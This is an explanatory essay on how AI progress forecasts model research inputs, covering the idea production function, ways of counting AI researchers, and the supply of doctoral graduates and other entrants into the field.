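# Researchers, doctoral graduates and compute as inputs to AI progress forecasts, and the effect of field size on rare breakthroughs

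## What forecasters count as inputs to AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as being able to do all the work of a programmer or an AI researcher. Many forecasters start by asking what goes into building better AI systems, how fast each input is growing, and how much progress that growth should produce. The main inputs are computing power ("compute") and research, which people do with growing help from AI systems. Most of the equations come from growth economics, where scholars had spent decades relating the number of scientists in an economy to its rate of invention.

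### More compute and better methods

Developers can make a model more capable by training it with more compute, which means more chips, better chips or a longer training run. They can also find better methods, so that the same chips produce a better model. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, an essay that simulates what happens once AI systems do the research, calls these methods "software", a term it uses for every source of progress other than additional compute: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), scaffolding (the programs around a model that let it use tools) and techniques that give a model more time to reason before it answers.

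Getting more training compute mostly takes money, chips and electricity. Better methods come from research, which takes both thought and computer time. To test a new way of ordering the training data, for example, a researcher writes the code, trains a small model and compares the result with that of the old method. Many ideas fail this test. The essay's simulation therefore treats cognitive labor and compute for experiments as the two inputs to software progress.

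*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) describes the same division in economic terms. Compute is capital, like other durable equipment, and capital "up to the present day" produces nothing until labor employs it. That qualification is sensible because an AI system that designs and runs its own experiments is compute doing the job of labor.

### The basic terms

Software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. If a lab needed 1,000 chips for a month to reach a certain test score last year, and needs only 500 of the same chips for a month this year, software efficiency has doubled. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, gives a test in the documentation of its GATE model: a developer should be indifferent between doubling software efficiency and doubling compute.

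Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Forecasters measure compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In a 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of the same size would then have ten times the effective compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports Epoch's figures for yearly growth in recent years. Compute grew by a factor of 3.6 and software efficiency by a factor of 3.0, so effective compute grew by a factor of about 10.7.

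Research labor is the work people or AI systems do to find better methods. Ten engineers who spend a month testing new training recipes supply ten person-months of research labor. A forecaster may also adjust for quality by counting an experienced engineer's month for more than a beginner's.

Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas, as distinct from training the final model or serving users. If a team trains twenty small models with different settings to choose one setting for a large model, the small runs use experiment compute. Compute per researcher is experiment compute divided by the number of researchers who share it. A lab with 10,000 chips for experiments and 200 researchers has 50 chips per researcher, which falls to 25 if the lab doubles its number of researchers and buys no chips.

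Research taste is skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from results. Forecasters express it as value per experiment. If two researchers each run ten experiments of the same size, and the first finds two usable improvements while the second finds four equally good ones, the second has twice the taste, at least on that small sample.

The parallelization penalty is the output lost because twice as many people working at once do not get twice as much done. Economists call it "stepping on toes". For example, two people may unknowingly try the same idea at the same time, or one may have to wait for the other's result before starting.

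Software efficiency requires the most caution of these quantities, because a single multiplier treats an improvement in method as worth the same at every scale, and some improvements are worth more at larger scales. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. Compute also grew as methods improved throughout the period for which there is data, so only the extra compute may have made some of the apparent software progress possible. *GATE* (2025), the paper that sets out Epoch's model, lists among the model's limitations that it reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and does not separately represent the availability and quality of data.

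A new method may reduce the compute needed to train a model or the compute needed to run it (inference). A complete measure of research returns would include both kinds of savings, but existing estimates for AI research use only training efficiency.

### The idea production function

To get from inputs to a rate of progress, forecasters need an equation. They call it the idea production function, and in words it reads: the speed at which software efficiency rises depends on how much research effort goes in and on how far the field has already come. Thomas Kwa uses a compact version in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note of February 2026 (METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do):

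S′ = S^(1−β) × R

S is software efficiency, S′ is how much it rises per unit of time, and R is research effort, which combines labor and experiment compute. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

A small example shows what β does. Let S start at 1, let R be 1, and let β be 0.5, which lies inside the range of 0.3 to 1 that Kwa assumes. In the first year S′ = 1^0.5 × 1 = 1, so S goes from 1 to 2. Software efficiency has doubled. Now the same team works a second year with the same computers, and R is still 1. This time S′ = 2^0.5 × 1, or about 1.41, and S goes from 2 to 3.41. The gain is larger in absolute terms, but as a percentage it has dropped from 100% to 71%. To double software efficiency again, the field would have needed R = 1.41, which is 41% more research effort than the year before. It would need another 41% the year after that, and so on for as long as it wanted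 to keep doubling. (The example holds the speed fixed within each year. Letting it change continuously alters the figures but not the pattern.)

Dividing both sides by S shows why. The growth rate is S′/S = R / S^β. If β were zero, the denominator would always be 1, and a team of constant size would produce the same percentage growth forever. At β = 1, that team adds the same absolute amount each year, so percentage growth fades quickly. For any β above zero, steady exponential progress requires steadily growing research effort. This is why the number of researchers, the supply of new ones and their access to compute matter to a forecast. If hiring and chip purchases level off, percentage growth in software efficiency slows, unless AI labor makes up the difference.

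Epoch's GATE equation has the same form, with two additions. It makes the parallelization penalty explicit by raising the research input to a power that represents crowding. It also reduces the growth rate towards zero as software efficiency nears an assumed physical maximum, which Kwa's version doesn't include.

The contentious part is then how to measure R, the research input. Economists who fit equations of this kind to other industries have used either dollars or full-time-equivalent researchers, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the methods. Both measures have flaws, since spending may rise with salaries without anyone doing more research, and a headcount gives a student the same weight as a laboratory's chief scientist. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* counts people in occupations relevant to AI research.

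AI labor is even harder to put on the same scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests writing it as C^γ × K, where C is the capability of the AI systems, K is the quantity of AI researchers (measured by the compute that runs them), and γ sets how much capability counts relative to quantity. With γ = 2, doubling capability would be worth as much as running four times as many copies. The paper treats the link from capability to research effort as the hardest part of its model to measure. A possible approach it mentions is to study directly how much AI speeds up research from start to finish.

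### What each family of forecasts takes as its labor input

The simplest forecasts have no labor input. In trend extrapolation, a forecaster plots some measure of capability over time and extends the line. Past growth in the number of researchers affected the line's slope, but the forecaster never has to specify that growth rate, and the method can't predict what would happen if the rate changed.

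Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when enough compute would be available to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the requirement from biological quantities such as the computation a human brain performs. The model does not include researchers either. Cotra instead assumed a rate at which methods improve, based mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed somewhat slower progress for transformative AI and said she had spent less time on this component than on any other.

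*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress at roughly 30% a year, against about 200% in Epoch's later data. The essay traces the error mostly to her benchmark. Matching an old image classifier was an easy task on which much of the possible gain had already been made, while frontier models still had room to improve. A forecast that counted researchers correctly could still have made this error if it was calibrated on the same task.

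Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 has an explicit labor input. In the model, human labor in software research grows by about 20% a year, rising to 25% after investors "wake up" to the economic potential of AI, and AI systems gradually take over research tasks from people. Compute for experiments takes the place of the machines and buildings in an ordinary economic model, and a shortage of it can hold back progress even when labor is plentiful.

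Epoch's GATE, a model of the world economy, measures the input to software research as annual investment in dollars. It calculates how much is invested by trading off current consumption against future consumption. GATE includes human workers only as the general workforce that produces goods and services, so to study a shortage of AI researchers with it, a forecaster would have to express the shortage in dollars.

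The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025, separates labor, experiment compute and research taste. Labor is the coding done by people and AI systems at the leading AI project. Labor and compute make experiments possible, and taste multiplies the value of those experiments. AI systems can improve at coding and taste at different speeds.

Kwa's model simplifies that one, with 8 parameters instead of 33. Human labor doubles every year until 2029 and grows by 10% a year afterwards. People work only on tasks that AI cannot yet do, so if AI has automated half of all research tasks, the same staff can put twice as much work into each remaining task. Kwa does not model taste separately because he sees its early forms as continuous with the planning involved in coding. He calls the parameter values "basically educated guesses", drawn from other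 models and from asking around.

"Labor" means different things in different models, so a growth rate taken from one may make no sense in another. The staff of a single leading company can double in a year while the worldwide field grows far more slowly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the difficulty of estimating returns to research from such counts. Too narrow a definition of the field leaves out people in adjacent fields whose work also drives AI progress, while too broad a definition includes people who contribute little.

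### Averages and outliers

Counting people also assumes that the differences among them can be ignored. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* makes this assumption explicitly, treating the rate of new ideas as the number of scientists times a constant discovery rate. Whether the assumption is harmless depends on how discovery rates are distributed among scientists.

Among a hundred adults, the tallest accounts for little more than 1% of their combined height, so leaving that person out barely changes the average. But a single billionaire in the group could own more than the other ninety-nine together. Statisticians call a distribution like that of wealth heavy-tailed, meaning that a few cases are so large that they make up much of the total.

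Suppose a field has a hundred researchers, of whom ninety-nine produce one unit of progress each and one produces a hundred. The total is 199, an average of about 2 per person, though nobody produces that amount. Hiring another hundred people would double total output if one of them were as productive as the exceptional researcher, but would raise it by only about half if all of them were ordinary. A forecaster who had only the headcount would use the same number in both cases.

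## Counting AI researchers and projecting their number

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so forecasters infer their number from papers, conference submissions, company headcounts and payrolls. Depending on the record used, estimates of the field's size range from a few thousand people to perhaps more than a million, and estimates of its doubling time range from a year to a decade.

### Four ways to count

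The most common method starts from published papers. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, assigns topics to papers, and analysts count the papers labelled as AI. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses these labels instead of keyword searches, which become unreliable as new terms appear, and describes the result as a conservative measure of core AI research. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), also uses OpenAlex for its counts of English-language publications. It notes that publication volume does not measure quality and that databases miss some research.

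The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-data project at Georgetown University, counts English-language AI articles with at least one author from a given country. Between 2019 and 2024, China had 459,932 such articles, or 25% of the world total, and the United States had 261,681, or 14%. Those shares imply roughly 1.8 to 1.9 million articles worldwide over the six years. Most papers have several authors, so together they list several million names, though many people appear repeatedly.

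Counts of distinct people are smaller. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports the AI Index's 2025 figures for "AI authors and inventors": 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The figures come from Zeki, a talent-analytics firm that does not track China. Since China publishes more AI articles than any other country, a world total based on them would omit a very large group.

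The number of names on papers can also rise when the number of researchers doesn't. Poleg's *Authors per AI Research Paper* finds that AI papers have larger teams than they did three decades ago. If 300 people write 100 papers a year in teams of three, and the same 300 people later write 100 papers a year in teams of six, the number of names on those papers rises from 300 to 600 a year.

Conference submissions give a more current picture. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, reported 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025, up 38% from 15,671 in 2024. But one researcher may submit five papers, and researchers often resubmit rejected papers to the next conference, so stricter reviewing can raise the total across conferences without any new researchers.

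Counts of papers and submissions are of little help in estimating how many researchers work at the companies that build the most capable models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses headcount estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek up to 2024 from PitchBook, which sells data on private companies. PitchBook does not separate researchers and engineers from product and operations staff, so Whitfill and Wu assume that the ratio between the two groups has stayed constant. If a company grew from 500 employees, including 300 in research, to 2,000, including 800 in research, its total staff would have quadrupled while its research staff grew by a factor of 2.7. A company with a newly popular product needs salespeople and support staff, so total headcounts probably overstate recent growth in research labor.

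A forecaster can also estimate a company's headcount by dividing its spending on staff by its average pay. Whitfill and Wu instead divided the staff costs in financial statements by headcount to get average pay. They had statements for DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For other years and companies, they looked up researchers' salaries in job postings and on pay websites, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total compensation.

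Estimates of headcount from spending depend heavily on that 40%. Suppose a lab spends $600 million a year on staff and advertises salaries of $200,000. If salary is 40% of compensation, the average employee costs $500,000 and the lab has 1,200 people. At 50%, the average employee costs $400,000 and the lab has 1,500.

The growth rates also differ, and the table converts several of them to yearly rates. The article figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory, which reports growth of 119% for China and 35% for the United States from 2019 to 2024. The last row is an assumption in Kwa's model for METR, because the company data above stop in 2024.

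| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI articles with a US author | 2019–2024 | 6% | 11.5 years |
| AI articles with a Chinese author | 2019–2024 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| NeurIPS submissions | 2024–2025 | 38% | 2.2 years |
| Human research labor in Kwa's model | until 2029 | 100% | 1 year |

### Why the definition matters

Suppose a field has one million people, of whom 3,000 work at the leading companies. If those companies double their staff in a year while the rest of the field grows by 10%, the whole field grows by 10.3%. A forecaster who watches only the total would hardly notice the companies' hiring, even if their staff were responsible for most of the progress.

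It is hard to tell from publications who is responsible for AI progress. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), but Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors* finds company researchers on only a small minority of AI papers. A count of authors therefore consists mostly of people who do not build the leading models. Secrecy probably explains part of the gap. Stanford HAI also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or dataset sizes of several of their largest systems, and their staff may be doing research that they never publish. But a count of company staff would leave out the outside researchers whose published work companies use without paying for it.

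The total can change enormously depending on who counts as a contributor. Stanford HAI reports that the code-sharing site GitHub had about 5.58 million AI projects in 2025, but only 206,880 had ten or more stars, which users give to projects that interest them. This fairly low threshold excludes 96% of the projects. It is not obvious where to set the equivalent threshold for researchers. A count of AI authors may include both the inventor of a new training method and someone who once added a neural network to a study of crop yields.

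Using the same definition of an AI researcher throughout a forecast matters more than finding the one correct definition. Suppose software efficiency tripled in a year when the wider field grew by 10%. A forecaster might infer that every 10% increase in researchers brings a tripling. Suppose the same forecaster then applied that rule to company staff, whose number doubles in a year. A doubling is slightly more than seven successive increases of 10%, so the forecast would be seven triplings in a year, an absurd gain of more than 2,000-fold.

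### Weighting people by their wages

The usual way to correct a headcount for differences in ability is to weight researchers by their wages, on the theory that employers pay more for people who contribute more. For example, a lab with 90 researchers who earn $200,000 and ten who earn $2 million has a headcount of 100. If each $200,000 researcher counts as one unit of labor, each $2 million researcher counts as ten, and the lab has 190 units. If the lab then replaces ten of its $200,000 researchers with ten who earn $2 million, the headcount stays at 100 but the weighted total rises to 280.

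In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Michael Douglas and Sergiy Verstyuk use a plain headcount and defend it with wage data. They find that real wages in the occupations they count have kept a constant premium over the general wage level since 1970. If average skill in those occupations had risen much relative to other work, the premium should have grown. A constant quality factor multiplies every year's headcount by the same number, so it doesn't affect the growth rate.

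This is reasonable for an average over decades, but their labor series covers everyone US statistics classify as a computer systems analyst or computer scientist. A few thousand AI researchers could become far more skilled or far better paid without changing that average much.

Wages also change for reasons unrelated to skill. If two companies bid for the same researcher and her pay doubles, her weight doubles too, although her work is no better. A forecaster can reduce this problem by using each grade's relative pay from one fixed year. Those weights would still capture only a researcher's value to her employer, which may be much less than her value to the field when she publishes a method that everyone uses. A researcher who will have an important idea next year may well earn ordinary pay this year. Wage weights can correct for differences in ability that employers already know about, but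 those may matter less than the unknown ones in a field where a few unforeseen successes account for much of the progress.

### The 5:1 ratio

Douglas and Verstyuk wanted to explain why AI research output has grown much more slowly than computing power. Over the long run, AI publications and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing resources doubled about every two. If output depended only on compute and rose in proportion to it, the two would have grown at the same rate.

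Their answer is that researchers are the larger input. They use a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard equation in economics:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is research output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers, and A stands for productivity and anything else the equation leaves out. The exponent α is the elasticity of output with respect to compute, meaning the percentage by which output rises when compute rises by 1%. Douglas and Verstyuk estimated α from labor's share of income rather than by fitting it to the AI data. In a competitive market with this production function, that share equals 1 − α. They found that employees receive about 80% of the value added in US research and development services, which makes α about 0.2. For the whole US economy, they found a much higher α, about 0.45.

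Compute that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 32 in ten years. The equation raises compute to the power 0.2, and 32 to the power 0.2 is 2, so ten years of growth in compute doubles output if the number of researchers stays the same. Doubling the researchers with compute held fixed would raise output by 74%, while doubling compute with the number of researchers held fixed would raise it by only 15%.

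The calculation leaves little room for growth in the number of researchers, which should matter more than anything else if labor has an exponent of 0.8. If the workforce had grown by 3% a year, output would have risen about 2.5-fold in ten years instead of doubling, unless productivity fell. Douglas and Verstyuk do use the actual labor series when they fit the model to the historical data, and they report that the model explains 88% of the variation in papers and 93% in patents. These figures are weaker evidence for the model than they appear, because two series that both rise steadily for decades will usually fit each other well.

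The ten-year doubling also doesn't fit recent progress. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index of performance on 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, and it doubled every two and a half to three years. Patents have grown about as fast since 2012. They suspect that AI's share of all computing has risen, which their compute series doesn't capture because it covers the entire computing sector. As evidence, they note that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Their labor series has the same limitation. If a growing share of computer scientists worked in AI, the number of AI researchers rose faster than the number of computer scientists, which may explain some of the faster progress.

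The exponent of 0.8 is also hard to apply to today's leading companies, because they spend heavily on chips. In his model for METR, Kwa gives labor only 12% to 35% of the combined weight of labor and compute.

### Researcher-years as trials

Davidson used the growth of the field in a different way in 2021, two years before his Full Takeoff Model. In a report for Open Philanthropy on "semi-informative priors", he estimated when researchers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. He used little more than the date when AI research began, the amount of effort since then and the fact that nobody had succeeded. He deliberately left out evidence about what existing systems could do.

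The method treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. In one version a trial is a calendar year. In another it is a 1% increase in the cumulative number of researcher-years, where one researcher-year is one person working for one year. Each failure lowers the estimate of that unknown chance. Let p be the probability that a forecaster would have given to the very first trial, and let n be the number of failures so far. The chance that the next trial succeeds is

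1 / (1/p + n)

and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (1/p + n + m − 1).

If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 600 (round numbers for illustration, not Davidson's), the next trial has a 1 in 1,600 chance of producing AGI. If cumulative researcher-years grow by 10% a year, ten years contain about 96 compounding increases of 1%, each of which is a trial. The chance of AGI in that decade is then 96 / 1,695, or 5.7%. With growth of 5% a year, there would be 49 trials and a 3.0% chance. If the cumulative total doubled every year, there would be nearly 700 trials and a chance of about 30%. The choice between counting the wider field and counting the staff of a few companies could therefore change the estimate several-fold.

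Even if a field that had been growing by 10% a year suddenly stopped growing, its members would keep adding researcher-years, and the cumulative total would nearly double over ten years. In the example, the chance of AGI within the decade would fall from 5.7% to about 4%.

Whether to believe this depends mostly on whether one accepts the assumption that each 1% increase is equally promising. A 1% increase took very few researcher-years in the 1950s and takes thousands today. The assumption fits the view that ideas get harder to find, but headcount data cannot confirm it.

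Davidson's central estimate, made before ChatGPT, was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and about 20% by 2100. It deliberately did not take benchmark results into account. It is now useful mainly as a baseline for what someone might have concluded from research effort alone.

### Projecting the labor series

Current models need a number of researchers, or an amount of human labor, for every future year. In Kwa's series, human labor doubles every year and then slows to 10% annual growth. If the slowdown comes at the start of 2029, human labor will by then be 8 times its level at the start of 2026, and by the start of 2035 it will be about 14 times that level. If it kept doubling, it would be 512 times that level by the start of 2035.

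Kwa gives no reason for the date or sharpness of the break. His compute series slows more gradually, with yearly growth falling from a factor of 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058. The AI Futures Project told a reader that growth in both compute and human labor in the AI Futures Model is "slower the further we project out", which suggests a gradual decline rather than a single drop.

The best reason to expect a slowdown is that companies would run out of people to hire. Suppose a company had 2,000 researchers at the start of 2026 and doubled that number every year. By 2033 it would need more people than all 220,520 American AI authors and inventors in the AI Index. If only a tenth of them had the right skills and wanted the job, the company would run out of people to hire in the middle of 2029. Four such companies competing for that tenth would run out in the middle of 2027.

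These starting figures are invented, but the calculation isn't very sensitive to them. With yearly doubling, a pool twice as large delays the limit by only one year, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about the pool's size and still roughly right about when hiring must slow down. Once companies had hired most of the suitable people, they could grow only about as fast as the pool. Kwa's 10% is at least compatible with that, since it lies between the growth rates of American and Chinese AI articles, though articles are an imperfect guide to the number of people.

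Migration gives some further support for a slowdown, at least for companies that hire mainly in the United States. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country. But a fall in migration doesn't reduce the number of researchers in the world, and companies can open offices abroad.

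The break could also be softer or come later. High pay draws in physicists, mathematicians and software engineers who are not in any count of AI authors, and companies can train people they would not have hired before. The supply of new doctoral graduates responds more slowly, because a doctorate takes years. Companies may also slow their hiring well before they run short of candidates, because AI systems have taken over some of the work. Human headcount would then level off while total research labor kept rising, so a forecaster who took slower hiring as a sign of slower progress would get the direction wrong.

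## Doctoral graduates and the other routes into the field

American universities awarded 295 doctorates in AI in 2024, and about 2,600 in all of computing. The leading companies could not keep doubling their research staff by hiring only these graduates, so they also have to hire experienced researchers, people from neighbouring fields and people without doctorates.

### How many people earn doctorates

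Most of the American figures come from two surveys. The first is the Survey of Earned Doctorates, which *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, from the US National Science Foundation's statistics centre (NCSES), describes as an annual census of people who earn research doctorates from accredited US institutions. The second is the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which collects data from university departments in the United States and Canada on their doctoral programs in computer science, computer engineering and information. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), more than 90% of graduates respond to the government survey, while an average of 73% of US institutions have responded to Taulbee. The government count is more complete, but Taulbee has data for 2025 and covers admissions, which give early warning of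 changes in the number of graduates.

Neither survey shows exactly how many of the doctorates are in AI. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* lists AI as a field within computing, but puts data mining and machine learning under interdisciplinary sciences. Between 2022 and 2024, AI doctorates rose 44%, from 205 to 295, while doctorates in data mining and machine learning fell from 259 to 220. The combined total grew by only 11%, so part of the increase in AI doctorates probably comes from relabeling.

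NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate and citizenship status* groups computing fields more broadly to allow comparison with earlier years. The education chapter of Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) uses Taulbee data to count new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry, academia or government. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* follows 63 academic units that reported every year from 2020 to 2025, so changes in who responded can't affect the trend.

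| Doctorates counted | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, US (NCSES) | 167 (2021) | 295 (2024) | 21% |
| AI plus data mining and machine learning, US (NCSES) | 464 (2022) | 515 (2024) | 5% |
| All computing, US, broad grouping (NCSES) | 1,988 (2014) | 2,982 (2024) | 4% |
| New AI PhDs with jobs, US and Canada (Stanford HAI) | 136 (2014) | 442 (2024) | 13% |
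| Computer science, 63 units, US and Canada (Computing Research Association) | 897 (2020) | 1,351 (2025) | 9% |

All the departments that answered the 2025 survey, not just those 63 units, awarded 1,909 doctorates in computer science, or 2,198 if computer engineering and information are included. In every row, the growth is far slower than the yearly doubling of human labor that Kwa assumes until 2029.

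### Where graduates go

Most new graduates take jobs in industry. The Computing Research Association found that, among people who earned computing doctorates in the United States in 2025 and whose type of employment is known, 62% went into industry and 32% into academia. Academia's share was larger in 2004, when 206 of the 391 computing graduates who had a definite job other than a postdoctoral position (53%) were going there. By 2024, NCSES counted 378 of 1,372 (28%).

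Between 2022 and 2024, while AI companies were expanding fast, the number of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose only from 280 to 288 in Stanford HAI's data, while the number who went into academia rose from 79 to 145. Postdoctoral positions may explain some of this shift towards academia. NCSES reports that, among computing graduates with definite plans, the share taking a postdoctoral position grew by at least 6 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. The shift may also have been temporary. For computing as a whole, industry's share of new PhDs in the 63 Taulbee units dropped to 55% in 2024 and was back at 61% a year later.

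Few graduates of US programs seem to leave the country straight away. Of the 2025 graduates whose location their departments knew, 93% took a first job in the United States and 23 people, or 1.6%, went to China. But the departments did not know where 621 of the 2,093 graduates had gone. If all 621 had left the country, the share who stayed would be only 65%. That is very unlikely, but the true share could easily be noticeably below 93%.

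### A stock-and-flow equation

To see what these numbers do to the size of the field, a forecaster can treat researchers as a stock, which changes only through the flows into and out of it:

next year's researchers = this year's researchers − leavers + new doctorates + movers from other fields

Consider a hypothetical field of 10,000 researchers. If 5% (500 people) leave in a year and 750 new doctoral graduates enter, the field grows by 2.5%, to 10,250. If 2,000 people also move in from other fields that year, it grows by 22.5%, to 12,250.

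A 20% increase in new doctorates would add 150 people and raise growth by 1.5 percentage points. The same percentage increase in movers would add 400 people and raise growth by 4 points. In a field that grows mainly through movers, a forecast of the growth rate could therefore be far off even if it predicted the number of doctorates exactly.

Growth also slows when the inflow is steady. Suppose that 750 doctoral graduates and 2,000 movers arrive every year and 5% of researchers still leave each year. Growth falls from 22.5% in the first year to 17.4% in the second and 4.8% in the eleventh. The field approaches 55,000 people, the size at which 2,750 leave each year, as many as arrive. Without the movers, it would level off at about 15,000.

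A count of people entering the field has to use the same definition as the count of people already in it. Doctoral students write papers, so a count of AI authors already includes many of them, and adding them when they graduate would count them twice. In a count of company staff, they enter when a company hires them. A researcher who leaves Google for Anthropic adds to Anthropic's staff but not to the size of the field.

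US figures suggest that new doctoral graduates are a small share of the people entering the field. If all of the roughly 2,600 people who earned a US computing doctorate in 2024 had gone into AI research, they would have added 1.2% to the 220,520 American AI authors and inventors in the AI Index. The 515 whose doctorates were in AI, data mining or machine learning would have added 0.2%. These percentages would be higher with a narrower count of researchers, but the count would have to be much narrower for 515 people to produce rapid growth.

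### Doctorates respond slowly

Computing graduates who earned doctorates in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral program, according to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. At that pace, a student who began in the autumn of 2025 will typically finish in 2031. Most people who will earn doctorates in the next five years have already started, so changes in salaries or government policy can add few people to that group.

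This delay explains why degrees and admissions moved in opposite directions in 2025. In the 63 Taulbee units, computer science doctorates rose by 16% from the year before to a record, while the number of new doctoral students fell by 15%. The Computing Research Association attributes the record to the large classes that entered from 2020 to 2022, and suggests that awards may be at or near their peak. The fall in new students will probably mean fewer graduates around 2031, although admissions in 2025 were still 18% above their 2020 level.

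Admissions may have fallen further since. *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* (Miller and Smith, 2026) reports that 55 major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than for the year before. Miller and Smith blame uncertain federal research funding, which makes universities reluctant to commit to students for five or six years. They work for the Association of American Universities, which lobbies for that funding. Their figures cover all subjects, so the fall in AI admissions could be smaller or larger. It would reduce the number of graduates mostly after 2031.

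Enrollment is an imperfect guide to later graduations. Students can drop out to take a job, and Miller and Smith describe cases in which losing a grant delayed a degree by more than a year. Even so, a forecaster can predict the number of doctorates in 2029 much better than the number of people who will switch into AI that year.

### People who come by other routes

Suppose the leading companies have a total of 3,000 researchers and want to double that number in a year. Departments in the Taulbee Survey knew of 935 new US computing PhD graduates who went into industry in 2025. Even if all of them had joined a leading company, they would have filled less than a third of the 3,000 new positions, and many of them do not work on AI.

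Neighbouring fields are a much larger source of potential AI researchers. In 2024, American universities awarded 5,958 doctorates in physics, mathematics and statistics, and electrical and computer engineering, according to NCSES. If a tenth of those graduates moved into AI, they would outnumber the 515 new doctoral graduates in AI, data mining and machine learning. People who finished their doctorates years ago can also move, and they don't need another six years of training.

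Some of the people who measured AI progress came to the field by these other routes. *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview with one of the two researchers whose efficiency estimate Cotra used in her forecast. Hernandez had been a data scientist at the video-streaming company Twitch before he joined OpenAI, and he described his team there as "mostly ex-physicists". This is one small team, but it illustrates why the share of researchers with a doctorate differs from the share who came through an AI doctoral program.

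There is no good public figure for either share at the leading companies. *Overview & Outlook* (2026), a report by the recruitment firm Burtch Works, finds that 24% of "AI professionals" had a PhD in 2026, down from 27% in 2025, and that 76% had any graduate degree, down from 91%. If nobody left, the workforce would have had to grow by a fifth without hiring anyone with a graduate degree, so a change in the sample probably accounts for part of the drop. The category is also much broader than research staff at a frontier company, where the proportion with doctorates could be far higher.

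Master's programs supply many more people than doctoral programs. Departments that reported to the Taulbee survey in both 2024 and 2025 awarded 27,515 master's degrees and 2,048 doctorates in the later year. Most of the master's graduates will not become researchers, but if 5% did, the field would gain nearly 1,400 researchers. A master's degree usually takes a year or two, so this source can grow or shrink quickly. In the same departments, master's enrollment fell by 25% in one year.

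### Running out of talented people

Fast growth eventually requires more movers than other fields can plausibly supply. To keep growing by 22.5% a year, the field of 10,000 in the example would need almost 21,000 newcomers in its eleventh year, up from 2,750 in its first. If the number of doctorates grew by 9% a year, as it did in the 63 Taulbee units, fewer than 1,800 of those newcomers would be new doctoral graduates, so the number of movers would have to rise from 2,000 to about 19,000 a year.

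Hernandez made a similar argument in Clearer Thinking's August 2023 interview *How quickly is AI advancing?* He thought it took exponentially growing investment from scientists and engineers to keep algorithms improving at a constant rate. Many people were changing careers to work on language models, but he expected that to end because "they'll just run out of new, super talented people". He considered limits on talent, money and chip improvement more likely than a shortage of data to stall progress. Still, he saw no sign that algorithmic progress was slowing, and called it a safe bet that it would continue at its current rate for perhaps ten or twenty years.

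His reasoning combines an idea production function in which ideas get harder to find with a finite number of people who can find them. But he did not estimate how many such people there were. He was also speaking when people did almost all AI research, so his argument now covers only the human part of research labor.

### Visas and migration

Among 2024 computing graduates who reported their citizenship, 61% held temporary visas, according to NCSES. The number of temporary visa holders had grown by 68% since 2014, compared with 37% for citizens and permanent residents. American visa policy can therefore restrict the inflow into the field both when students apply to enter the country and when graduates try to stay.

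The second restriction would take effect much sooner. In the illustrative field without movers, suppose that 450 of the 750 new doctoral graduates (60%) hold temporary visas. If half of them had to leave, the inflow would fall to 525 and growth would drop from 2.5% to 0.25%. A reduction in student visas would take about six years to have the same effect on the number of new doctorates.

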